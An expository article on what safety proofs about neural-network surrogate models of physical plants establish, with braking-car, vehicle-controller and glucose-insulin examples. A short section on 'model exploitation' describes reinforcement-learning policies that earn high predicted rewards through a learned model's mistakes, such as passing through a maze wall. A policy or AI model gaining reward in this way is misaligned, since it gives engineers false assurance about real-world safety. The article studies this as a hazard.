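# What a proof about a learned plant model establishes about the physical system

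## What is proved when the plant is a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with software, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Control engineers apply it to machines that act on the physical world, such as cars, aircraft, insulin pumps and robots. They divide such a system into a *plant* and a *controller*. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car on its road or a patient's body. The controller is the program that reads measurements and chooses actions, and today it is often a neural network. Each action changes the state of the plant, which in turn changes the next action. Together, the plant and controller form the *closed loop*.

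Verification software works on a description of the plant, and most methods are designed for equations from physics. A newer practice is to train a neural network, called a *surrogate*, on recorded behaviour to predict how the plant responds to an action, and then to verify the controller against the surrogate. The resulting theorem is about the controller and the surrogate. Whether it also holds for the physical plant, such as a car or a patient, depends on how the surrogate differs from the plant, which is an empirical question.

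A car must stop before it reaches a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall and its speed v, and the controller chooses only the distance at which to brake fully. The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its true deceleration on a dry road is 5 m/s². A car with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m, so braking at 42 m is safe but braking at 36 m is not. The engineer does not know the true deceleration, but she has a surrogate model that she fitted to data.

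### Why engineers learn the plant

One reason to model a plant with a neural network is that good equations may not exist. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021) describes building an analytical model of a complex system as difficult, slow and sometimes impossible. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) gives soft robots as an example of systems whose motion has no analytical form. Equations may also be unavailable because a supplier doesn't disclose how a component works. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) treated the hydraulic unit of a real car brake as such a component. They recorded its commanded and delivered pressures on a test bench, then trained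 a network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the next delivered pressure from the last ten values of each.

In other cases equations exist but take too much computation to analyse. A learned replacement may reduce the computation, but this depends heavily on its form. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) took a cruise-control benchmark with a neural-network controller and replaced the simulated car with two neural ordinary differential equations, which are networks that output the rate at which the state changes. The analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original plant, 0.86 seconds with a linear learned plant and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one. The controller was verified as safe with all three plants. This agreement is some evidence that the two networks approximate the simulated car well in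 the one scenario analysed, but it is not evidence about a car on a road, because the training data came from the simulation.

### The form of the theorem

Write f for the plant, g for the surrogate and c for the controller. At each time step k the state is xₖ, the controller chooses the action c(xₖ), and the surrogate gives the next state:

xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ, c(xₖ))

The engineer then fixes a set X₀ of starting states, a set U of unsafe states and a number N of time steps. The theorem reads:

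**For all x₀ in X₀ and all k from 0 to N, xₖ is not in U.**

A proof covers every starting state in X₀, usually infinitely many, whereas a thousand test drives check only a thousand. It does not cover starting states outside X₀ or anything that happens after step N. Some requirements also include a goal. For example, the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) counts a system as verified if it avoids the forbidden states at every step and ends inside a target set.

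The engineer wants to make a claim of the same form about the car, with f in place of g, but f does not appear in the proof.

### Two ways to prove it

Engineers prove statements of this kind mainly by computing reachable sets or by finding an invariant set.

The *reachable set* contains all states that the closed loop can enter from X₀ within a given time. The software starts from X₀, computes the set of possible next states, and repeats this on each new set up to step N. If none of the sets overlaps U, the theorem holds. Suppose the surrogate car slows by 6 m/s every second and starts braking at a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, between 36 and 37 m from the wall. After one second, the speed is between 13 and 14 m/s and the distance between 19 and 21 m. After two seconds, the ranges are 7 to 8 m/s and 8 to 11 m, and after three they are 1 to 2 m/s and 3 to 7 m. From every starting state in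 the box, the car stops between 2.7 and 6.9 m before the wall.

With a neural network in the loop, the exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the software computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. For a point mass controlled by a small network, Everett reports that one method took 0.023 seconds and returned a set about 650,000 times larger in area than the smallest box around sampled trajectories. Another took 670 seconds and returned a set within a factor of 13 of that box's area. The faster method analysed the controller and the dynamics separately, so it allowed for combinations of state and action that the closed loop never produces. An enlarged set that misses U still proves safety. If it touches U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the closed loop cannot enter.

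An *invariant set* is a region that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. If such a region contains X₀ and excludes U, the system is safe for as long as it runs, and there is no need to follow its trajectories step by step. Wei and Liu describe the region with a *safety index*, a function φ of the state that is zero or negative inside it. The condition to prove is that φ(xₖ) ≤ 0 implies φ(xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0. Other work calls much the same kind of function a *barrier function* or *barrier certificate*.

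From every state in the region, some permitted action must lead to another state in the region, a property Wei and Liu call persistent feasibility. The condition "the car has not reached the wall" lacks this property because it includes a car 5 m away at 20 m/s, which cannot stop in time. For the surrogate car, which can brake at 6 m/s², a suitable index is φ = v²/12 − d, the stopping distance minus the distance available. Under full braking both terms shrink at the rate v, so φ stays constant and a car inside the region stays inside. The real car can brake at only 5 m/s², so v²/12 shrinks at the rate 5v/6 while d still shrinks at the rate v, and φ rises at the rate v/6. A real car that starts at the edge of the region therefore leaves it at once, even though the calculation for the surrogate is correct.

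Finding the barrier function and checking it can be separate steps. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) presents a method that obtains a candidate barrier from simulations of a ground vehicle steered by a neural network, then checks it with a solver for nonlinear constraints. The proof rests on the solver's check, since the simulations supply only a guess.

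When the model includes random noise, the theorem bounds the probability of staying safe. Mazouz and colleagues use a function B that is never negative, is at most η on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, and whose expected value grows by at most β per step. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN). For one network model of a pendulum, with five hidden layers, this bound was 0.124 when the state space was divided into 480 regions and 0.492 with 1,920 regions. The pendulum and network were the same in both runs, so the difference comes from how finely the state space was divided, and a low bound is weak evidence of danger. A high bound is a guarantee about the network plus Gaussian noise, which is how the paper defines its system. The noise is an assumption and does not measure how far the network departs from a real pendulum.

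### Four combinations of verdict and fact

A controller can be safe or unsafe with the surrogate, and safe or unsafe with the plant. The braking car produces all four combinations.

The surrogate that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop. If the controller brakes 36 m from the wall, the surrogate stops with 2.7 m to spare, and software will prove that the controller is safe in this model. The real car, which brakes at 5 m/s², hits the wall at √(400 − 2·5·36) = √40, or about 6.3 m/s. This is *false assurance*, a proof of safety in the surrogate for a controller that is unsafe on the physical system. A surrogate is *optimistic* if, in at least some states, it predicts safer outcomes than the plant delivers.

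A surrogate that decelerates at 4.5 m/s² needs 44.4 m to stop. Braking with 42 m left therefore fails in the surrogate, and the software can report the failing run as a refutation of the controller. But the real car stops after 40 m, with 2 m to spare, so the run is a *spurious counterexample*, a failure in the surrogate that would not occur in the physical system.

| | Plant safe | Plant unsafe |
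|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate safe** | Correct proof (brake at 42 m, surrogate with 6 m/s²) | False assurance (brake at 36 m, surrogate with 6 m/s²) |
| **Surrogate unsafe** | Spurious counterexample (brake at 42 m, surrogate with 4.5 m/s²) | Genuine counterexample (brake at 36 m, surrogate with 4.5 m/s²) |

False assurance is harder to detect than a false counterexample and can do more harm. An engineer who receives a counterexample has a specific run that she can often repeat on a better simulator or on the machine. When the software wrongly reports success, she has no such run to check, and may first learn of the error from a collision.

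Spurious counterexamples also differ from the inconclusive results that enlarged reachable sets produce. In the braking example, the surrogate does hit the wall, but when an enlarged set touches U, even the surrogate may have no failing run. The verification tool in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these cases. If its enlarged set overlaps the unsafe states, it simulates the system from 1,000 random inputs. It returns "unsafe" if one of the simulations fails and "unknown" otherwise.

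In an experiment from the same paper, a small change to the plant model changed the verdict. Tran and colleagues trained a network to keep a car at a safe distance behind another car. The lead car brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap has to stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. With a linear plant model, the tool proved safety for initial lead speeds between 27 and 30 m/s and found failures at lower speeds. When the team added a friction term of 0.0001·v², the tool returned "unsafe" for every speed range, including those it had proved safe with the linear model. At 30 m/s, the term shifts the acceleration at which the car settles by about 0.045 m/s², less than a hundredth of the lead car's braking command.

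The team called the result surprising and attributed it to training the controller on the linear model. Friction may not account for all of it, since the linear model advances in discrete steps and the one with friction runs in continuous time. Both plants were also sets of equations rather than real cars. Still, if the model with friction is closer to reality, every proof with the linear model gave false assurance, and nothing in those proofs would have revealed the problem.

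### Why a small average error is not enough

Engineers train a surrogate until its average error on recorded data is small, then report its average error on data that they held back. This average does not bound the error in any particular state. Suppose a surrogate is tested on 100 stops and predicts the deceleration exactly on 99 of them, but on the last it predicts 6 m/s² where the car achieved 5. The average error is only 0.01 m/s². But the theorem covers all starting states, and in the one where the surrogate was wrong, the car that brakes at 36 m hits the wall. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, conclude that models fitted to average error describe a system well on average, but that a verified property carries over to the system only if the analysis accounts for all deviations between the two. Small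 errors can also add up when a model uses its own predictions as input over many steps, as *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (2020) notes.

An *over-approximation* meets the requirement. It is a model that allows every behaviour of the system it stands for, and possibly more. It gives a set G(x, u) of possible next states instead of a single next state g(x, u), and f(x, u) must lie in G(x, u) for every state x and action u that can occur. The proof then transfers to the plant by induction. The plant's initial state lies in X₀, the model's set of initial states. If the plant's state at step k lies in the model's reachable set for that step, the model allows the plant's next state, so that state lies in the reachable set for step k + 1. The plant therefore never leaves the model's reachable sets, and if these avoid U, so does the plant.

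This argument fails at the induction step if the surrogate only approximates the plant. The plant's next state is near the surrogate's prediction, but it may lie outside the set that the software has checked, and from then on the proof does not cover the plant's behavior.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes containment of reachable sets as both necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the plant. It is necessary because without it the plant can reach some state that the model cannot. If the unsafe set U contains only that state, the model is safe but the plant is not.

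In the braking example, the engineer can turn the surrogate with 6 m/s² into an over-approximation by adding an *error bound*, a number that the difference between surrogate and plant does not exceed. With a bound of 1 m/s², the model allows any deceleration from 5 to 7 m/s². The worst case is 5 m/s², so a proof now requires braking at 40 m or earlier, and braking at 36 m no longer passes. The proof holds for the real car because the true deceleration is within the range, though at its edge.

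A wider bound gives more protection but causes more false alarms. With a bound of 2 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s² and the required distance grows to 50 m, so the software would reject a safe controller that brakes at 42 m. Engineers who calibrate such models therefore look for the smallest sets that still contain the data.

The cautious surrogate, which brakes at 4.5 m/s², is not an over-approximation, because it excludes the true deceleration. Its "safe" verdicts about the wall are still all correct on the dry road, since harder braking always shortens the stop. But if another car is close behind, the danger is braking harder than its driver expects, and the same surrogate underestimates this danger. The range from 5 to 7 m/s² contains the true deceleration, so it can be used for both questions. Whether a surrogate is conservative therefore depends on the requirement, even though containment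 of the plant's behaviour does not.

Some forms of containment are stricter than others. Lützow and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum at rest that a single disturbance moves to either angle a or angle −a, where it remains at the next step. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, so the sets taken separately permit a jump from a to −a that the pendulum never makes. This extra jump does not matter when checking whether the pendulum ever enters a forbidden angle. Questions about the order of events require a stricter form of containment, in which the model's set of whole trajectories contains every trajectory of the plant.

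When a paper on a verification tool describes its reachable sets as "sound", the word usually means that they contain every output of the network, which is how Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define it. Such sets over-approximate the surrogate's behavior. Whether the surrogate over-approximates the car is a separate question, and a tool that receives only the network and the controller cannot check it.

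### When the bound itself is false

On a wet road the car slows by only 3 m/s². It needs 400/6 = 66.7 m to stop, and if it starts braking 40 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s, twice the speed of the earlier collision. The proof with the error bound is still mathematically correct, but it shows only that a car stops within 40 m if its deceleration is between 5 and 7 m/s², so it doesn't apply to the wet road. The engineer could widen the range to include 3 m/s², but every proof would then require 66.7 m, even on dry roads.

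The brake experiments of Lützow and colleagues show the same problem with real hardware. They recorded eight braking runs on one disc and pad, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. A single conventional model fitted to six of the runs had a mean squared pressure error of 0.175, against 0.010 to 0.023 for models fitted to one run each. Because no single curve described the brake in all conditions, the team added ranges of uncertainty to the model, just wide enough for its reachable sets to contain all six runs. The sets also contained the two runs that the team had held back. They did the same for the neural surrogate of the hydraulic unit, using all eight runs, and its sets were wider than those of the physics-based model.

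The team then changed the plant by doubling the gain of the pressure controller, and recorded one more run. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start, the measured pressure rose faster than the old sets allowed. A safety proof that relied on those sets would have lost its basis at that moment, even though the disc and pad were the same and only the software had changed. The team restored containment by enlarging the sets to include the new run.

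The statistical guarantee behind such sets is modest with so little data. The expected probability of covering a new run is at least 1 − p/(m + 1), where p is the number of fitted uncertainty parameters and m the number of runs. With six parameters and six runs, this bound is about 14 per cent. For the neural surrogate, with 18 parameters and eight runs, the bound is negative, so there is no guarantee. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would take considerably more runs, and that the guarantee covers only runs *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which roughly means new runs from the same mix of conditions. More data of the same kind would improve the bound for that mix, but would not extend the guarantee to a road surface absent from the recordings.

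No finite set of measurements removes this limit. Nobody can compute the true reachable set of a physical system, so engineers can check containment on the samples they have but cannot prove it in general, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes. The difficulty is older than learned surrogates. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which deals with models written as equations, makes the physical system's safety conditional on the model's adequacy. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds that any model deviates from the real system to some extent. Adequacy is harder to judge for a neural surrogate because its weights have no physical meaning that an engineer could compare with the real brake.

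One response is to test the model while the machine runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes a monitor that checks whether the verified model could lead from one measured state to the next. As long as the check succeeds, the proof covers the new state. If it fails, the system can switch to a fallback such as an emergency stop. On the wet road, the monitor would detect within moments that the car is slowing at 3 m/s² rather than 5 or more. But by then the brakes are fully on, the wall is less than 40 m away, and the controller has no safer action available.

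## A vehicle controller proved safe on the network it was built from

In the braking example, the engineer had already chosen the controller and used the surrogate only to check it. Wei and Liu use their surrogate to build the controller as well as to check it. Before each action, their controller runs a neural network that predicts the vehicle's next state, and it accepts only actions whose predicted result is safe. The safety theorem is about this same network, which also replaces the vehicle in the tests. This makes the method, first posted in 2021, about the clearest case of a proof relative to a surrogate.

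### Choosing an action with the network

The vehicle has to follow a reference path. At each time step the controller looks for the action that brings the predicted next state as close as possible to the next point on the path, subject to one safety condition:

φ(xₖ₊₁) ≤ max{0, φ(xₖ) − γ·dt}

Here φ is the safety index, dt is the length of a time step and γ is a positive constant. Inside the safe region, where φ is zero or negative, this is the invariance condition from the braking example. Outside it, the index must fall by at least γ·dt per step, so the vehicle returns after a finite number of steps.

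The difficulty is that xₖ₊₁ comes out of a network with a hundred or more units. Each unit computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0), a function called *ReLU*. General-purpose solvers do badly with the many kinks that these functions create. Wei and Liu therefore replace each unit with linear inequalities and a switch s that must be 0 or 1. They first work out a lower bound L and an upper bound M for ẑ from the ranges of the inputs. If L is negative and M positive, the unit becomes:

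z ≥ ẑ, z ≥ 0, z ≤ ẑ − L(1 − s), z ≤ M·s

Suppose ẑ lies between −2 and 3. When s = 1, the third inequality becomes z ≤ ẑ, so with the first it gives z = ẑ. When s = 0, the fourth becomes z ≤ 0, so with the second it gives z = 0. The inequalities therefore describe the unit exactly, and the switch is needed only for units whose sum can change sign.

The whole task is now a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such problems find the best action. In a tracking test without the safety condition, the average error was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.012 for a method that tries 100,000 random candidates and keeps the best. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of units. One step took 0.36 seconds with 100 units and 0.84 seconds with 200. With three layers of 200 units each, it took more than two seconds,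 which Wei and Liu considered too slow for real-time control.

### Tuning the index so that a safe action exists

The obvious index for avoiding an obstacle is φ₀ = D − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and D the smallest distance allowed. It ignores speed and therefore lacks persistent feasibility, like the condition "the car has not reached the wall". Wei and Liu use a richer form:

φ = D^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂·ḋ + β

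The term ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes. It is negative when the vehicle approaches, so a fast approach raises the index and makes the controller react earlier.

An evolutionary search sets the three parameters α₁, α₂ and β. It draws many sets of values from a normal distribution, scores each set, shifts the distribution towards the sets with the lowest scores and repeats. The score is the share of sampled states from which no permitted action meets the safety condition. For an obstacle in the plane, Wei and Liu sampled 40,000 states around it. The search ended at α₁ = 0.172, α₂ = 4.107 and β = 0.447, and with these values every sampled state had a safe action. Values that engineers had tuned by hand in earlier work (2, 1 and 0.1) left some states near the obstacle without a safe action.

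Checking sampled states is enough to prove the condition for all states if the samples are dense enough and each has an action that meets the condition with some margin. The required margin grows with the spacing of the samples and with how fast the index and the network's output change between states. Under these conditions, the closed loop of controller and network never leaves the safe region. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables (four for this vehicle), which Wei and Liu name as a limitation.

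### Two hundred drives inside the network

The training data came from a simulated *unicycle*, a simple vehicle model. Its state consists of a position in the plane, a speed and a heading, and its controls are acceleration and turning rate. Wei and Liu then generated 100 random tasks in which the vehicle had to avoid an obstacle and 100 in which it had to follow a moving target while staying between a minimum and a maximum distance from it. They ran every task with each of the three indices.

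| Share of tasks | Distance only (φ₀) | Tuned by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: safety limit violated | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle: no safe action at some step | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| Following: safety limit violated | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Following: no safe action at some step | 57% | 18% | 0% |

The 100% in the first column is partly due to the starting states, which Wei and Liu chose so that the simple index would fail. The comparison still shows that tuning matters, because only the learned index always left the controller a safe action.

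Wei and Liu used the network to simulate all of these drives, computing the next state after each action, "to avoid model mismatch". In the notation of the braking example, g stood in for f in the tests as well as in the proof. The tests could therefore reveal a mistake in the solver, the tuning or the code, but no error in the network, however large. A network trained on data from the wrong vehicle could have produced the same column of zeros. Wei and Liu warn that the chosen actions "may be unsafe for the actual dynamics".

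For the three network sizes used in the experiments, the average error in the predicted rates of change was between 0.138 and 0.150, in a measure that combines velocity, acceleration and turning rate. If an error of 0.15 were entirely in the velocity and pointed at the obstacle, the vehicle would be 0.15 length units closer to it after one second than the network predicted. A real controller would measure the vehicle's position again at each step and correct part of this drift, but the experiment does not show how much, or whether the learned index leaves enough margin for the rest.

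The training data came from the unicycle equations, so the controller could have been run on those equations as well. That would have measured the mismatch between the network and the equations. It would not have established anything about a physical vehicle, but it would have been the first test that could expose an error in the network.

### What later controllers added

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *System-level Safety Guard*, ran that kind of test. They encoded the network in a similar way but added margins for its prediction error, sensor noise and imprecise actuators. Using a tiny network, with hidden layers of eight and four units, the controller steered a simulated vehicle through a maze without collision. The vehicle moved according to its own equations rather than the network's predictions. The margin for the network was its largest error on a dense set of samples, 2 cm in each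 coordinate and 1.5 degrees in heading, and the network had been trained on those same samples. The theorem assumes that no error anywhere exceeds this figure. Unlike Wei and Liu's method, this one does not guarantee that a safe action will still exist at the next step.

In *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) made the computation 10 to 100 times faster by replacing the exact description of each unit with upper and lower bounds. With three layers of 100 units, for example, a step took 0.008 seconds instead of 0.255. In one trial, they introduced a small mismatch by having the controller plan with a slightly wrong version of the network, while the vehicle still moved as the exact network predicted. With an index tuned for the exact network, the vehicle hit the obstacle. When they tuned the index for the worst case within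 the bounds, which took 19.4 hours instead of 4.6, the vehicle stayed clear. This repair was possible because they could compute how far the two versions of the network differ. They could not compute how far the network differs from a real vehicle, and they state that they did not consider that mismatch.

The most recent and most demanding test comes from Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (November 2026). *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* presents a *safety filter*, a program that passes on a planner's action unless a learned barrier function indicates that it needs correcting. They trained a network on data from a simulated racing car whose tyres can lose grip, then tested the filter using the simulator's own equations. In 200 obstacle layouts not used for tuning, at 4 m/s, the car collided or left the track 12 times with the planner alone and never with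 the filter.

For comparison, Vamsi and colleagues tried a filter with a barrier derived by hand from simpler textbook equations, which leave out tyre slip. It was unsafe in 70 layouts at 4 m/s and in 58 at 3.5 m/s, where the planner alone had failed once. A certificate for the wrong model was therefore much worse than no certificate. In this case, the learned model was closer to the simulated car than the textbook equations were.

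The learned filter's success is an experimental result, not a theorem. The filter may relax its barrier conditions, at a penalty, when it cannot meet them all. At 6 m/s the front tyres reach their limit and the filter steers the car into the wall. The barrier's training also depends on the network, because a state is labelled safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated with the network, avoids the obstacle. Vamsi and colleagues raised the filter's threshold until no unsafe state in a held-out sample passed as safe, but that sample's labels also came from the network. They leave open whether the filter transfers to hardware, and neither of the other two teams drove a physical vehicle.

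### Why a chosen controller looks safer than it is

A surrogate's errors are more harmful when the engineer also uses the surrogate to choose the controller. Suppose she has ten candidate controllers that all stop the real car at the same distance from the wall. The surrogate's errors in predicting this distance are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. The surrogate is right on average for any one candidate, but the engineer picks the one with the largest predicted distance. Because the real distances are equal, that candidate is also the one with the largest error. Her choice therefore appears 1.54 m safer than it is, on average, although it is no safer than the other nine. The probability that the surrogate overstates the chosen controller's distance from the wall is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent.

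This can produce false assurance. Suppose all ten controllers would need one more metre to stop, so each hits the wall. Each has a 16 per cent chance of looking safe in the surrogate, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82 per cent. If the engineer picks one that looks safe and verifies it, the software will correctly prove that it is safe in the surrogate.

The argument holds as long as each candidate's prediction errors average zero, even if the errors are not normal or independent. The winner's predicted margin is at least as large as that of the truly best candidate. On average, the truly best candidate's predicted margin equals its true margin, and no other candidate has a larger true margin. So the winner's predicted margin is, on average, at least as large as its true margin. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith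 and Robert Winkler.

The effect is proportional to the spread of the errors and grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 2.5 m for a hundred and 3.2 m for a thousand. It shrinks when the candidates' true margins also vary. If those margins have a standard deviation of 1 m, the best-scoring of ten candidates looks 1.1 m safer than it is, but it is also truly 1.1 m better than the average candidate. Choosing with a surrogate is therefore still worthwhile, but the chosen candidate's score should not be used as the estimate of its safety.

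Wei and Liu's controller makes such a choice at every time step. It admits unsafe actions that the network wrongly predicts to be safe and rejects safe ones that the network wrongly predicts to be unsafe, so the prediction errors among admitted actions tend to overstate safety. An exact solver makes this bias worse than a random search does, because it finds the action with the best predicted outcome, even when that prediction is wrong. Their tests could not reveal the bias because the network's predictions were correct by construction.

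### Policies that exploit a model

In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves a controller, called a *policy*, by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A policy trained inside a learned model may earn high predicted rewards through the model's mistakes, which is called *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which a route through a wall reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. The problem is worst where training data are sparse. The errors for the ten braking controllers were random, but a policy in training can move towards the regions where the model is wrong, so the calculation for ten candidates may understate the bias.

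*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if one ranks policy A above policy B and the other ranks B above A. It proves that practically any two models that do not rank all policies identically are exploitable, as long as the policies can vary continuously. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large.

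A second theorem limits the loss. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single step. The models cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions if the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most:

H = ½·[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

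With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Increasing H to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, and it is of little use for networks that predict a single next state, like Wei and Liu's. If the predictions of two such models differ even by a millimetre, δ is 1 and H falls to 1 + ε.

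Few studies have measured the effect, and their results are mixed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a trained policy that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. It cautions that models of other tasks may be less accurate. For robots, *WoVR* (2026) describes how errors build up over long predicted sequences until the model predicts successes that did not occur, which training then reinforces. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a correction for models that overestimate how well failing actions will turn out. The correction improved the predictions, but using the model to pick the best of several actions brought no statistically established benefit.

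### When choosing adds no bias

This selection bias does not arise if the engineer fixed the controller before anyone trained the surrogate. She did not use the surrogate to select the controller, so if the surrogate's errors average zero, its error for this controller also averages zero. Retraining the surrogate until the proof succeeds brings the bias back, because she is then choosing among surrogates. If she needs to compare candidate controllers, she can use one surrogate to choose a controller and another, trained on separate recordings, to estimate its margin. This works to the extent that the two surrogates' errors are independent.

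*WoVR+* (2026) reports a comparison of the first kind, made before any training inside the model. Two policies each attempted three tasks, 120 times per task in a learned model and 120 times per task on a real robot. The success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the model ranks these policies correctly, but the model could still overestimate their success, because adding 20 percentage points to every real success rate would give a correlation of 1. The result also doesn't show that the agreement would hold after training in the model.

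An error that is the same for all candidates also adds no selection bias, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. It can still be dangerous. A surrogate fitted to dry roads overestimates the safety of every controller on the wet road, including one the engineer finalized years earlier.

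## Glucose models that predict the wrong effect of insulin

An engineer can sometimes find a surrogate's error before there is a controller by testing the surrogate against a known fact about the plant. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) did this for networks that predict blood glucose. They used formal verification to try to prove a statement about the surrogate alone.

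Here the plant is the body of a person with type 1 diabetes, whose immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin. Insulin lets other cells take up glucose from the blood, so without it glucose rises to harmful levels. An *artificial pancreas* automates part of the treatment. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm predicts future glucose and chooses a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much insulin is a more urgent danger than too little, because it can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death, and the pump can't raise glucose. The insulin takes up to 90 minutes to start working and can stay active for more than seven hours.

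Equations for glucose and insulin have many parameters that differ between patients, and some of their variables are hard or impossible to measure, so researchers train networks on sensor and pump records. Kushner and colleagues tested networks that predict glucose 60 minutes ahead from 14 inputs, which are the glucose readings and insulin doses at seven times over the past 30 minutes. They tested whether the networks satisfy the law that, other things equal, more insulin must not raise predicted glucose.

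### How a network learns the reverse

People with diabetes usually take a large dose of insulin, called a *bolus*, just before a meal. The meal raises glucose within the hour, while the insulin acts more slowly. If the network's inputs include the dose but not the meal, it can learn to predict that insulin raises glucose.

A test on held-out data can miss this mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient takes one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate. Within an hour, 10 g of carbohydrate raises glucose by 40 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 10, so the records show a net rise of 30 mg/dL per unit. A network that learns "plus 30 per unit" predicts every recorded meal perfectly, including those held out for testing. But if the patient takes a unit without eating, glucose falls by 10 mg/dL, while the network predicts a rise of 30. The link between insulin and rising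 glucose is useful for forecasting, but a controller needs a model of the effect of insulin itself.

Kushner and colleagues offer meals as the explanation for their results but did not isolate the effect of meals. They had removed data in which a meal fell between the input readings and the predicted time, but meals eaten slightly earlier, or never logged, could still have led the networks to predict the wrong effect of insulin.

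Automated pumps can create the same false association without any meal. They deliver more insulin when glucose is already rising (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026, *PMB-NN*), so high doses precede high glucose in pump records too.

### Two copies of the same network

To test the law, Kushner and colleagues placed two identical copies of a network side by side. Both copies receive the same glucose readings and the same insulin doses, except that one dose is higher in the second copy by an amount ε between 0 and 0.1 unit. Write F for the network, G for the glucose readings, I for the doses and I′ for the doses with the increase. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two predictions:

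z = F(G, I′) − F(G, I)

The network satisfies the law for that dose if the largest possible z over all permitted inputs is zero or negative, and violates it otherwise.

Both copies consist of ReLU units, so the inequalities and switches that Wei and Liu used for their vehicle can also describe them exactly. A mixed-integer solver then searches for the inputs that maximize z. It returns an upper bound on z and, if the law fails, a pair of inputs that violates it. Kushner and colleagues repeated the search for each of the seven dose times.

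The researchers had to define which inputs were possible. Glucose could be anywhere between 40 and 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose under test could be anywhere from 0 to 5 units, and the other six doses were at most 0.1 unit each, because two large doses within half an hour would be unusual. Checking small increases in the dose is enough, because larger increases are made up of small ones. If no increase of up to 0.1 unit ever raises the prediction, then an increase from 1 unit to 3 doesn't raise it either.

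### Three networks with nearly the same error

The first network, M1, has two layers of eight units. M2 processes glucose and insulin in separate groups of units before combining them, as equations that model the body do. M3 has the same structure as M2, but its weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer must be zero or negative, and all later weights must be zero or positive. A ReLU unit never gives a smaller output for a larger input, so extra insulin cannot raise M3's prediction. Whenever a training step pushed a weight across its limit, the program reset it to zero.

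The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses more weight. The last row shows a comparison model that predicts no change in glucose.

| Model | Error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | More insulin never raises the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 46 | 63% | False |
| M2 | 47 | 62% | False, by up to about 250 mg/dL per unit |
| M3 | 46 | 61% | Proved |
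| No change | 56 | 58% | True, because it ignores insulin |

An engineer choosing by test error would have no reason to prefer M3, since M1 has a slightly larger share of predictions within 20 per cent than M3 does. But in the worst case, M2 predicts that 0.1 unit of insulin, a typical background dose from the pump, *raises* glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

### Would a real patient produce such inputs?

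The first violating pair that Kushner and colleagues show for M2 has glucose readings of 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77. Increasing the dose given 15 minutes before the last reading from 0.09 to 0.2 units raises the prediction from 287 to 313 mg/dL. They note that glucose seldom zigzags like this in patients, and that a pump would not normally deliver zero insulin at such high readings. A solver that searches all inputs within the limits can return one that no patient would ever produce.

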